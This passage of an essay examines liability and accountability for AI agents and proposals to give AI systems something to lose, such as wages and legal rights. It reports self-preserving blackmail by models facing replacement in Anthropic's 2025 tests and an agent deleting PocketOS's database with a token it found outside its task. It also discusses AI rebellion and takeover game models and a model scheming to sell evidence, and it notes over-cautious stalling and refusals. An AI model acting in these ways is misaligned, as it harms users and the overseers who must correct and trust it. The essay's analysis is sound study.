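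If the joinery firm were in Lyon, however, it could not use the directive to get its £20,000 back. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a summary of the directive, says the directive concerns damage to natural persons, meaning human beings, not companies. ActuIA adds that it does not cover lost money. The firm would have to rely on other law and on its contract with the seller, and the contract may not help. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves an AI agent's losses with the client. A large bank could easily bear such losses, but its wealth gives it no financial reason to prevent them once a contract has passed them to someone else.

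The European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove that someone's fault had led an AI system to harm them, but later withdrew it. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) count the withdrawal as part of a general retreat from regulation just as companies are deploying more agents. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies have contributed to a system. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that by late October 2026 the Parliament was split over whether to revive such rules. One Green member suggested that harmful AI should not be excused as innovative, any more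 than a phone charger that explodes in someone's house.

However, it is harder to say whether an AI agent is defective than whether an exploding charger is, because no invoice agent will catch every fraud. If an agent misses a fraud in 1 month out of 100, and a good bookkeeper misses one in 3 months out of 100, a court might reasonably decide that the agent is not defective. The owner would then still be £20,000 short, despite having bought a better service than the bookkeeper's.

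### Insurance

Liability insurance can pay for harm that a company cannot pay for itself, but the companies that most need it have the weakest reasons to buy it. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 who insures against the whole $100,000 harm spends seven-tenths of his premium on losses his victims would otherwise have borne. In his model, a risk-neutral injurer who cannot pay for all the harm never buys insurance. A risk-averse one, who values a gamble at less than its average payoff, buys none if his assets are below a certain level.

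Governments can make insurance compulsory, as most do for drivers. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2004) finds that this tends to make people more careful when insurers can observe how careful they are, because careless parties then pay higher premiums. It tends to make people less careful when insurers cannot observe this, because a careless party pays the same as everyone else and no longer fears the loss. Governments can also bar companies with few assets from a risky business, but that may keep out small firms that would have done more good than harm.

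An insurer can cheaply check some precautions for an AI agent, such as whether the agent has a payment cap and calls suppliers about new bank details, much as it might check a warehouse for sprinklers. It would find it much harder to judge how well a model's training has prepared it for frauds that nobody has tried yet. AI agents also tend to fail together. Ten thousand bookkeepers make their mistakes at different times, which lets an insurer cover the losses from everyone's premiums. If ten thousand firms use the same model and a fraudster finds a message that fools it, all their claims may arrive in the same week.

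An insurance policy also helps only with the losses it covers. If the seller's policy excludes harm done by AI, or pays no more than £1,000,000, a claimant can recover the uncovered loss only from the seller's own assets.

### Blame without a culprit

Someone may accept all of this as a way to compensate victims and still think it unfair to hold people responsible for what a machine did. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this responsibility gap in 2004, three years before Sparrow wrote about autonomous weapons. He traced it to machines that learn, because their makers and operators cannot fully predict or control what the machines will do.

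Strict liability avoids this difficulty because it makes a company pay without claiming that anybody there did wrong. The payment is more like a cost of doing business than a punishment. Fault-based rules don't avoid the difficulty so easily. In California, the statute allows a developer to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which is Matthias's point.

Another philosopher, Daniel Tigard, denies that there is a gap. Holding people responsible takes several forms, including asking them to explain themselves, expecting them to put things right and judging their character. He thinks these practices are flexible enough to deal with harm done by machines. His argument is persuasive in the case of the missing £20,000. The owner can ask the seller why the agent did not ring the merchant, and expect a refund and a better agent, without deciding whether any engineer deserves blame.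 The argument is less persuasive for Sparrow's war crime, where an explanation and a software update would seem inadequate.

Medsker and Virmani argue that talk of a machine's autonomy hides the human decisions behind what it does. When an AI agent deletes a company's live data, they write, people set its permissions, designed its training and approved its use. This is true, but it doesn't answer Matthias, who denied that the people who build and use these machines control the outcome. Medsker and Virmani themselves say that no single party controls every link in the chain.

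A case from April 2026 shows how many companies can be involved when an AI agent causes harm. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes how an agent deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental companies. The agent came from the company Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, it found that its login details did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do so, it searched for a token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Thirty hours later, the founder of PocketOS was still restoring service for his customers.

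Four companies had a part in the loss, and any of them might have prevented it. A court could divide the loss among them, but that can weaken each company's reason to take care. Suppose the expected loss is £20,000 and any one of the four could prevent it by spending £6,000. If each expects to pay a quarter of the loss, each has £5,000 at risk, so none will spend the £6,000 unless they can agree to share the cost. A negligence rule would avoid this problem if courts could say which company ought to have acted.

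Whatever rule the courts use, liability cannot satisfy the wish to see a wrongdoer suffer. If a machine caused the harm, and its makers were neither malicious nor reckless, nobody deserves to suffer for it. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher called this a retribution gap. People who think retribution is a bad reason to punish anyone may not regret the gap, but Danaher warned that those who still want to punish someone might turn on a scapegoat.

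### The nearest employee

Suppose the owner of the joinery firm keeps the agent and also pays a clerk to approve its payments. The clerk has an hour a month for two hundred invoices, or 18 seconds each. When £20,000 goes to a fraudster, the clerk's name is on the approval and he loses his job.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a position like the clerk's a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may take the blame for a failure he had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The clerk has something to lose, but his involvement hardly makes the payments safer, because he has no time to use his judgement.

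For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used. The doctors were in the best position, because their systems flagged possible problems but the doctors made the final decision and answered for it. The bank staff had to explain the results of systems that approved or refused loans. "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer," said one banker, who had not made the decision and could not see the reasons for it. A loan officer recalled two very similar applicants, one accepted and one refused, and could only tell the second that he was sorry. Two branch managers thought the system had missed something important in bankruptcies caused by medical bills or natural disasters, but they could do little to correct it.

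Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers remain answerable for decisions that the AI now largely makes. The management workers described a subtler form. A recruiting director said that his team usually followed the system's recommendation, and that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". A worker can blame the system if he follows its bad advice, but only himself if he overrules good advice. The more he fears for his job, the more likely he is to follow the system, even when he suspects it is wrong.

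These interviews are good evidence that workers have to explain decisions they did not make. They are weaker evidence for Elish's claim, because the workers mostly described awkward conversations and friction at work, and having to explain a refusal is much less serious than being sacked for a disaster. Sixteen people are also too few to show how common the problem is. *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a SmarterArticles essay on who takes the blame for AI agents, mentions a multi-year field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology that also found that workers were expected to justify an AI's decisions.

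Companies are now getting advice that could put more people in the clerk's position. SmarterArticles reports that in September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether they agreed that "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." Of the 29 who answered, 72 per cent agreed, 17 per cent disagreed and the rest were neutral. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore feared that talk of agents deciding things would help firms and governments escape responsibility, and imagined the excuse: "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement, and Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought that treating agents as autonomous might be fine when little is at stake. These answers are predictions,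 since none of the experts had seen the two kinds of governance compared in practice.

The organisers recommended naming a human who is accountable for every decision. They also recommended governing the whole system, including the developers and the company that uses it, so that people share the responsibility. SmarterArticles sees a tension between the two, because writing a name on a form is much easier than dividing responsibility among several companies. The tension is smaller if the person named can stop the agent, change its settings and refuse to sign when there is too little time to check. At the joinery firm, that person is the owner.

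Liability law gives the clerk only limited protection. It can make the joinery firm pay a supplier whom its agent has harmed, but the firm can still blame an employee and decide whom to sack.

### Where a firm's stake runs out

A firm's stake in avoiding mistakes can provide much of the protection people want from a bookkeeper's stake. The seller of the invoice agent will add a phone call before each payment to a new account if refunds cost it more than the calls do, and its motive does not weaken with fatigue as a bookkeeper's might. The people who run the company respond to expected losses even though their software does not. But this works only if the firm can pay for the harm and someone can trace the harm to the firm.

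*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, proposes separating two failures that writers on liability used to treat as one. In the first, the injurer cannot pay. In the second, a "disappearing defendant" could pay but is never caught. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If victims can trace only one loss in four, a court can in principle restore the company's incentive to take care by making it pay four times the harm whenever it is caught. If the company has £10,000 and has done £1,000,000 of harm, multiplying the damages by four has no effect because the company already cannot pay for the harm.

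AI agents could easily produce harm that nobody traces. Suppose an update causes the invoice agent to overpay every bill by £1. The joinery firm loses £200 a month, and the owner may never notice. If ten thousand similar firms use the agent, together they lose £2 million a month. The seller could afford to refund them, but it has no financial reason to look for the fault because no one is asking for a refund. The records that Bryson wants developers to keep would help if someone other than the seller could read them.

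Good records do not help when the harm exceeds what the firm can pay. A start-up with a few employees and a rented model can sell an agent that moves other people's money worldwide, and if the agent fails badly, the company can simply close. Requiring insurance or a minimum level of assets would make more money available for compensation. But no company or insurer could cover the losses from a large enough disaster, such as a failure that stopped payments across a country, and even a rich developer would be in the same position as Shavell's utility with its nuclear plant.

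Safety rules that apply before anything goes wrong do not have this weakness. If a regulator requires every payment agent to ring the supplier before paying into a new account, and checks that the agents do so, the seller has to comply whether the firm is worth £10,000 or £10 billion. But the regulator needs to know in advance which precautions matter, and the company that built the agent will often know that better.

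## The proposal to give machines something to lose

A fine can make the seller of an AI agent careful, but the agent loses nothing. Some researchers want to give AI systems something to lose. They worry mostly about a system that is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and capable enough to try to escape their control. At present, such a system would have little reason not to try. If its developers discovered its goals, they would retrain it or shut it down anyway, so a failed escape would leave it no worse off.

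Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose paying AI systems for their work. A developer would let each system spend its wages on nearly anything, after checking that the purchases were safe, and would stop paying any system that rebelled. Their example is an AI that cares only about making paperclips. It can buy some if it cooperates, but if it rebels and fails, it loses all its future wages and the paperclips it could have bought with them.

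### The price of cooperation

Wages alone could be ruinously expensive. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of seizing all the resources in the universe, and that it is risk-neutral, so that twice the resources are worth twice as much to it. Rebellion is then worth half of everything on average, so the developer has to offer more than half. That assumes the AI is certain the developer will pay. If it thinks the chance is only 51 per cent, the offer has to exceed 0.5 / 0.51, or about 98 per cent of everything. The AI would have good reason to doubt such a promise, and if the developer did hand over that much, the AI could easily take the rest.

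Thornley and MacAskill therefore want developers to train AI systems to be risk-averse about resources, so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. The function they use as an example is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and u is how much that wealth is worth to it. Having nothing is worth 0, $100 is worth 0.63 and $500 is worth 0.993. No fortune is worth more than 1, so once the AI has a few hundred dollars, the rest of the universe adds almost nothing.

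For this AI, a 50 per cent chance of total success is worth 0.5. A 51 per cent chance of receiving x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). Cooperation is the better choice when

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which works out as x > 100 × ln 51, or about $393.18. An offer of $394 is enough. If the AI discounts future income at 10 per cent a year, the developer can provide that with a wage of about 10 cents a day.

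The price depends heavily on how far the AI believes the developer. With the chance of a successful rebellion fixed at 50 per cent, the necessary offers are:

| AI's estimate of the chance of payment | Offer to the risk-averse AI | Offer to a risk-neutral AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $70 | just over 50% of everything |
| 90% | $82 | 56% of everything |
| 60% | $180 | 83% of everything |
| 51% | $394 | 98% of everything |
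| 50% | no offer is enough | no offer is enough |

Thornley and MacAskill admit that it may seem silly to prefer a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the universe, but they argue that the preference is consistent, so a clever AI would not necessarily reason its way out of it. The preference also stays the same as the AI gets richer. People often become readier to gamble $100 once they have a million, but an AI with this function would not become bolder after years of earning wages.

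An AI can also be too risk-averse. Suppose it can steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success, or cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394. The AI in the example values the theft at 0.09 and cooperation at 0.50, so it cooperates. An AI ten times as risk-averse values the theft at 0.63 and cooperation at 0.51, so it steals. The margin for error is wider when an AI is less risk-averse than intended. An AI 10,000 times less risk-averse than the one in the example would cooperate for about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be a bargain for the work of a very capable system.

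### Where the scheme could fail

Payment won't persuade an AI to cooperate when the AI is more confident of winning than of being paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this might be true of extremely powerful systems. They hope developers will already have made deals with weaker systems, paying them to reveal their real goals or to do the research that would make later systems safe.

The training might also fail. A developer can teach a model to turn down risky bets of up to $1,000 and then test it on bets of $100,000, but nobody can safely test the most important case, a real chance to take over the world. One reason to try the training anyway is that, according to Thornley and MacAskill, risk aversion may carry over better than most trained goals, because it is simple and many different degrees of it would work.

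Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Thornley, tested part of the training in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character, with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained four fairly small language models to behave as if the description were always in their prompt. The ideal agent would take a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, but would also take a 75 per cent chance of $600 over a sure $5. On the standard questions, the two models from Google's Gemma family did about as well after training as they did when given the written description, while the two Qwen models, from Alibaba, improved much less. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right *degree* of risk aversion.

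All four models also developed a stronger preference for quick rewards, which nobody had intended. This could matter for the wage scheme, because Thornley and MacAskill suggest that when nobody can yet judge an AI's work, as with much safety research, people could promise to pay once they can. They calculate that waiting five years would raise the price from $394 to about $633. An AI that cared mostly about immediate rewards might ask for far more or ignore the offer. Dhoot and colleagues leave open whether the preferences they instilled are coherent enough for payment to secure a model's cooperation.

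Without such training, newer models may be moving away from risk aversion. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna et al., 2026) found that the leading models of 2026 were generally closer to risk-neutral than older ones in simple gambles, although Claude Opus 5 remained more risk-averse. A developer could not afford to pay risk-neutral systems. But Mikaelson and colleagues point out that choices between hypothetical bets may be a poor guide to what a model would do with real power.

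Risk aversion could make a well-meaning AI dangerous. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that cares only about human welfare and is risk-averse about it. It might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good, because of a tiny chance of a hellish future. It might even try to wipe out humanity to rule out such futures. They advise developers not to give this kind of risk aversion to an AI whose only goal is to maximise welfare.

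### A stake in future trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that capable AI systems should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies do. They do not assume that AI systems are conscious. Their argument concerns systems of roughly human ability, which might defeat humanity in a conflict but could not be sure of winning. It starts from a game-theory model in which humans and AI systems can each attack the other or leave it alone.

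| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and AIs are in what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3,000 if both keep the peace and 1,000 if both attack. But if humans keep the peace, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking, and if humans attack, the AIs get nothing unless they fight back. Attacking is therefore better for the AIs whatever humans do. The same is true for humans, so both sides attack.

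Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect humans to shut them down. A right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose that under such a right humans still make the AIs work for them, but treat them well enough that the AIs' payoff is 1,500 and the humans' is 3,500. The AIs would then rather obey than fight, since fighting gets them only 1,000. But this works only if the AIs get more than 1,000 and humans get more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, no split gives both sides enough. Every improvement in the AIs' treatment would also lower the humans' payoff, so the AIs could expect humans to take the right back one day.

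Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. A company might give an AI computing power for the AI's own projects in return for a cure for a disease. If either side cheats, the other can sue. Each deal may be small, but an attack would end all future deals, and Salib and Goldstein think these would soon be worth more than anything an attacker could seize. They do not claim that people and AIs could just sign a contract not to attack each other, since nobody would be left to sue after a successful attack.

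These rights do not guarantee peace. In the final version of Salib and Goldstein's game, each side does best by cooperating if it expects cooperation and by attacking if it expects an attack. The argument also requires humans to have something worth buying, and Salib and Goldstein concede that the rights will do little good once that stops being true. They would refuse AI systems other rights that people have, including the rights to reproduce and to have privacy, because an AI can copy itself in moments and could use privacy to build up its powers unseen.

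The game uses assumed numbers and treats humanity as one player and AIs as another. In practice, a single company that cheated its AI systems could ruin the reputation of everyone else who deals with AIs. But the argument does identify a kind of stake that a threat of punishment cannot provide, since an AI that already expects the worst has something to lose only if somebody first gives it something worth keeping.

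### Whether a machine could believe the offer

All these schemes require the AI to trust people before people can trust it, and developers have made that hard. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that researchers routinely lie to models to see how they behave in invented situations, and that developers control nearly everything a model sees. No law stops anyone from defrauding an AI. A model that receives a generous offer could reasonably conclude that it is in another test.

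The draft policy would have a company reserve a pair of markers for statements it promises are true. Only a few authorised staff could use the markers, software would strip them out of anything customers typed, and a compliance officer would review every use each quarter. The company would also keep the files of models it had deployed, so that it could later compensate them for harm they suffered by helping. The policy would make some research harder, because some of researchers' most useful experiments depend on deceiving the model. Forethought, the research organisation that also published the wage proposal, presents the policy as a rough draft.

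The table of offers shows how much such promises could be worth. If the AI thinks its chance of being paid is 60 per cent rather than 51, the payment needed to secure its cooperation falls by more than half. At 50 per cent, no payment is enough. A fake offer in one experiment could lower the AI's estimate enough to make a later, real offer useless.

Researchers have little evidence about whether payment motivates present models. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. To see whether Claude 3 Opus would stop misleading them, they offered it a chance to object to tasks it did not want to do, along with up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. The model took the deal more than three-quarters of the time, and the researchers did donate the money. But offering money changed its behaviour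 no more than offering to pass its objections on to Fish, who works on model welfare. In this case, the chance to be heard seems to have had the effect that payment is meant to have under the wage scheme.

A reward can also encourage the behavior it is meant to expose. Transformer notes that if a company offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence that a model had schemed against it, a model might scheme, keep the evidence and sell it.

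### How a small stake can make an agent reckless

A stake can also make an agent behave worse than it would without one. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a mathematical model of an agent that has to stop working when its budget runs out. In the paper's example, an AI assistant's budget is the user's satisfaction. A satisfied user adds 10 points, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. If the budget reaches zero, the user ends the conversation and the assistant can earn no more points.

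Suppose the budget is 10 and there is time for one more answer. The assistant can ask the user for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give an extremely detailed one.

| Action | Possible results | Average, counting all losses | Average, with losses cut off at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | always +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

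The moderate answer is best for the user when all the losses are counted. But the assistant has only 10 points to lose, so it loses the same 10 points whether the total loss is 20 or 100. It therefore gives the extremely detailed answer and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a disaster in which the user bears nine-tenths of the loss. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this limited liability. It is the same problem as with the judgment-proof company that skimps on precautions, except that here the software itself makes the risky choice.

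An assistant with no budget, which only added up the user's gains and losses, would have given the moderate answer. So would an assistant with a large enough budget. On these figures, with one answer left, that means a budget above 50. A smaller budget gives the assistant only a little to lose and makes it reckless.

Survival, the other force in the model, has the opposite effect, because an agent whose budget runs out also loses everything it could have earned later. Suppose the assistant had a thousand answers to go instead of one, each worth about 7 points. The extremely detailed answer would then gain it a few points now but carry a 5 per cent chance of losing nearly 7,000, an expected loss of about 350. The assistant would do better to keep asking for more detail until its budget could absorb a bad answer. The user would get at least eleven requests for clarification in a row before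 getting an answer.

An agent under this kind of pressure can therefore be too cautious while it has a long future and too bold near the end, even though its goal stays the same. The model assumes an agent that calculates perfectly, so it doesn't establish that language models behave this way. It does show that the problem can arise without bad motives, since nobody told the assistant to gamble or stall.

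The wage scheme deals with only part of this. Risk aversion stops the AI from gambling its wages on a takeover. But if the joinery firm's invoice agent had wages worth $394 to lose, that stake would stay the same however large the fraud was, just as the bookkeeper's job does.

### Models that faced replacement

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests showing what can happen when an AI model acts as if its survival were at stake. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. When the company's new direction also conflicted with the model's assigned goal, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. Most of the models tried blackmail at least sometimes when they faced replacement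 without a goal conflict. The models almost never did so when they faced neither replacement nor a goal conflict.

The researchers designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models would blackmail anyone at work. The models might also have been acting out a familiar plot. But there is some reason to take the result seriously. When Claude Opus 4 had to say whether it thought the situation was real or a test, it resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was a test.

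Later models did much better. Anthropic reported in 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had avoided blackmail completely in this test. It credited training that teaches models why some conduct is wrong. Models may recognise such a famous test, so a perfect score is weaker evidence than one on a new test. Still, the improvement came from changing how the models responded to the threat of replacement, without giving them anything more to lose.

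The 2025 models could have behaved as they did without a real interest in surviving, and the tests cannot show whether they had one. People worried because the models appeared to have a stake in staying switched on and, to protect it, acted against the executive who could switch them off.

### Tying the machine's loss to the owner's

On Hardin's account of trust, the bookkeeper looks after the owner's money because he wants to go on working for her. Wages and trading rights would give an AI system a similar interest in its relationship with people. That interest would weaken if the relationship were about to end, as it does for the bookkeeper who retires on Friday. The wage of 10 cents a day is worth $394 only if the payments continue indefinitely. If the AI expected its developer to retire it in 30 days, the developer would have to pay about $13 a day to offer it the same amount.

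If the invoice agent lost its wages whenever the owner learned of a fraud, it would have the same reason to hide one as the frightened bookkeeper. If it lost them only for frauds it failed to report within an hour, it would have a reason to tell her at once. The stake is the same in both cases, but only the second arrangement aligns the agent's interests with hers. Thornley and MacAskill make a related point about hedge funds, which design bonuses so that traders who are cautious with their own money take more risks with the fund's.

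The machine must have something to lose, and its losses must rise and fall with those of the person relying on it. This doesn't require any good will from the machine. According to the argument that sanctions sustain trust, mutual dependence and guilt help align people's losses in this way. A machine's owner would have to align them through the terms of payment, so she must be able to tell good work from bad at least some of the time.

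Risk aversion would make it easier to keep an agent honest. Suppose an agent expects to receive $394 for honest work, which it values at 0.98 on a scale where no sum is worth more than 1. Audits catch one cheat in 20, and a cheat who is caught gets nothing. However much the agent could steal, a 95 per cent chance of getting away with it is worth at most 0.95, so it stays honest. A risk-neutral agent would cheat for anything above about $415. But if audits caught only one cheat in 100, a large enough theft would be worth nearly 0.99 to the risk-averse agent, and it would cheat too. Baier would say that an owner who depends on these arrangements is relying on wages and audits rather than trusting the agent.

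## Whether present AI systems respond to risk

Wages and audits can keep an agent honest only if it acts differently when it stands to lose more from a mistake or a theft. People who complain about machines commonly assume that an AI system will act the same way whether it is booking a table or emptying a bank account. Some researchers test this by telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer and counting how often it declines to answer. Others give an agent working tools and watch what it does when someone else could get hurt.

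### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a model scores 1 point for a correct answer, loses λ points for a wrong one, and scores 0 for abstention, which here means saying that it doesn't know. Let c be its confidence, the probability it gives to being right. Answering then earns, on average,

c × 1 − (1 − c) × λ

which is above zero only if c is greater than λ / (1 + λ). When a mistake costs 1 point, the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. When a mistake costs 3 points it should be at least 75 per cent sure, at 10 points 91 per cent, and at 100 points 99 per cent. This is Coleman's condition for placing trust, with a gain of 1 and a loss of λ, except that the model has to decide whether to trust its own answer.

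The same rule applies when the joinery firm's invoice agent decides whether to pay an invoice or hold it for the owner. Suppose paying a genuine invoice promptly is worth £20 to the firm, and holding it is worth nothing. For an £80 invoice λ is 4, so the agent should pay if it is at least 80 per cent sure that the invoice is genuine. For a £20,000 invoice λ is 1,000, so it should pay only if it is at least 99.9 per cent sure. An agent that is 95 per cent sure of both should therefore pay the first and hold the second.

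An agent can break this rule either because its confidence is wrong or because it doesn't act on it. The owner loses £20,000 either way, but the remedies are different.

### Told the price, many models answer anyway

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models under this scoring rule, raising the penalty in steps up to 100. The models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2. They answered school mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote to be extremely hard. Each model also had to report its confidence. As the penalty rose, the share of questions on which the models abstained barely changed.

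On the hardest questions this was ruinous. Wang and colleagues rescaled the scores so that at any high penalty a wrong answer costs just under 1 point, while abstaining still scores 0. They then worked out what each model would have scored if a simple program had read its stated confidence and applied the λ / (1 + λ) rule for it. These are some of their results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above:

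| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from its own decisions | Score with the rule applied from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| Qwen3-Next (reasoning version) | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

GPT-5-nano's stated confidence in its answers averaged about 50%, yet it kept answering when the penalty for a mistake was at least ten times the reward for a correct answer. The outside program raised the scores of all ten models, by between 0.31 and 0.69. Every score was still below zero, so each model would have done better by abstaining on every question.

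That last result complicates the paper's main claim, which is that models often have useful estimates of their own uncertainty but fail to use them. On Humanity's Last Exam, several of the estimates were very inaccurate. The Qwen model's stated confidence was off by about 82 percentage points on average, which is too inaccurate for any rule to turn into good decisions. The claim has better support on the graduate-level science questions, where GPT-5-nano's confidence was off by only about 9 points but its decisions agreed with its confidence just 57 per cent of the time. Averaged over all penalties, the outside rule would have raised its score from 0.156 to 0.264.

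The instructions may also have pushed the models towards answering. They described the model as a careful expert test-taker and asked for its "best answer", even though it was supposed to consider abstaining. In a second version, Wang and colleagues told the models to use their confidence and to abstain if it was too low, but this made almost no difference.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, got much the same result from 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's reasoning model. They tested the models on school mathematics, medical exam questions and GPQA. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1 per cent of questions while getting more than 10 per cent wrong. At a penalty of 100 points per wrong answer, a model that gets 10 per cent wrong and the rest right loses an average of 9.1 points per question. Models built for long reasoning were no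 better, and some were among the least responsive to the penalty.

### Always sitting an exam

Language models can explain expected value, yet they guess when they don't know an answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, attribute this to how developers grade models. Most of the popular tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. Developers choose data and methods that raise these scores, and so they select for guessing.

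On a set of factual questions called SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly every question, and more than three-quarters of its answers are wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. Yet o4-mini scores slightly higher on the usual measure, the share of questions answered correctly.

Kalai and colleagues then tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with the scoring stated in the question. All four abstained more as the penalty for a mistake rose. When a mistake lost as many points as a correct answer gained, telling the models about the scoring raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. The gains for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were smaller. But the models responded far too little to the higher penalties of 3 and 9, where all four again scored less than they would have by never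 answering.

These results conflict with the flat lines that Wang and colleagues found, probably in part because the instructions were worded differently. Kalai and colleagues told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below a stated threshold, such as 75 per cent. Wang and colleagues gave only the points and left the model to work out the threshold. Kalai and colleagues also used bigger models than most of those Wang and colleagues tested.

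### Competent at gambling, bad at gambling on themselves

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) had already suggested that models have the necessary skills but don't combine them. It tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the most extreme condition, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best, yet the models refused only 6 to 42 per cent of GPQA questions.

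Wu and colleagues then replaced the question with a plain gamble, offering the same models four boxes to choose from with the same points at stake. This time the models refused 93 to 99 per cent of the time. They could identify a bet with nothing to win as a bad one when they did not also have to answer a chemistry question and judge their own answer.

Separating the three tasks helped, as expected if the difficulty lies in doing them all at once. Wu and colleagues had the model answer the question in one request, estimate its confidence in a second, and decide in a third whether to submit the answer. With a penalty of 8, GPT-4o's average score on GPQA rose from −3.21 to −0.05. Listing the same three steps in a single request hardly helped. Using separate requests did slightly worse when the penalty was so small that even a blind guess was worth making, because the models refused too often.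 They then scored slightly below models that weren't told the scoring rules.

The model makes this mistake in one of the answers that Wu and colleagues print. It gives its confidence as 95 per cent and states that a wrong answer loses 8 points, then declines to answer because the possible loss outweighs the gain. But the expected score from answering is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55, so it should have answered. It considered the size of the penalty but not the small chance of incurring it. People make the same error, as when an over-careful bookkeeper holds every invoice.

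Newer models are close to risk-neutral in simple gambles. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a choice between a 50 per cent chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15, and found the sure amount at which each model switched. A chooser who cares only about the average payoff switches at about 10. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, giving up a good deal for certainty. GPT-5.1 switched at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, the the closest to neutral that the test could register. Rewording the choice made almost no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6.

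Claude Opus 5 was less steady, and its switching point moved by up to about 1.5 tokens depending on how the researchers laid out the choices. Its choices also depended more on what the gamble was about. GPT-5.6 Sol decided most gambles by arithmetic alone, even when the story around them mentioned legal or moral constraints. That would make it predictable, but an owner might not want an agent that treats a payment to a sanctioned company like any other. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, very often refused to choose.

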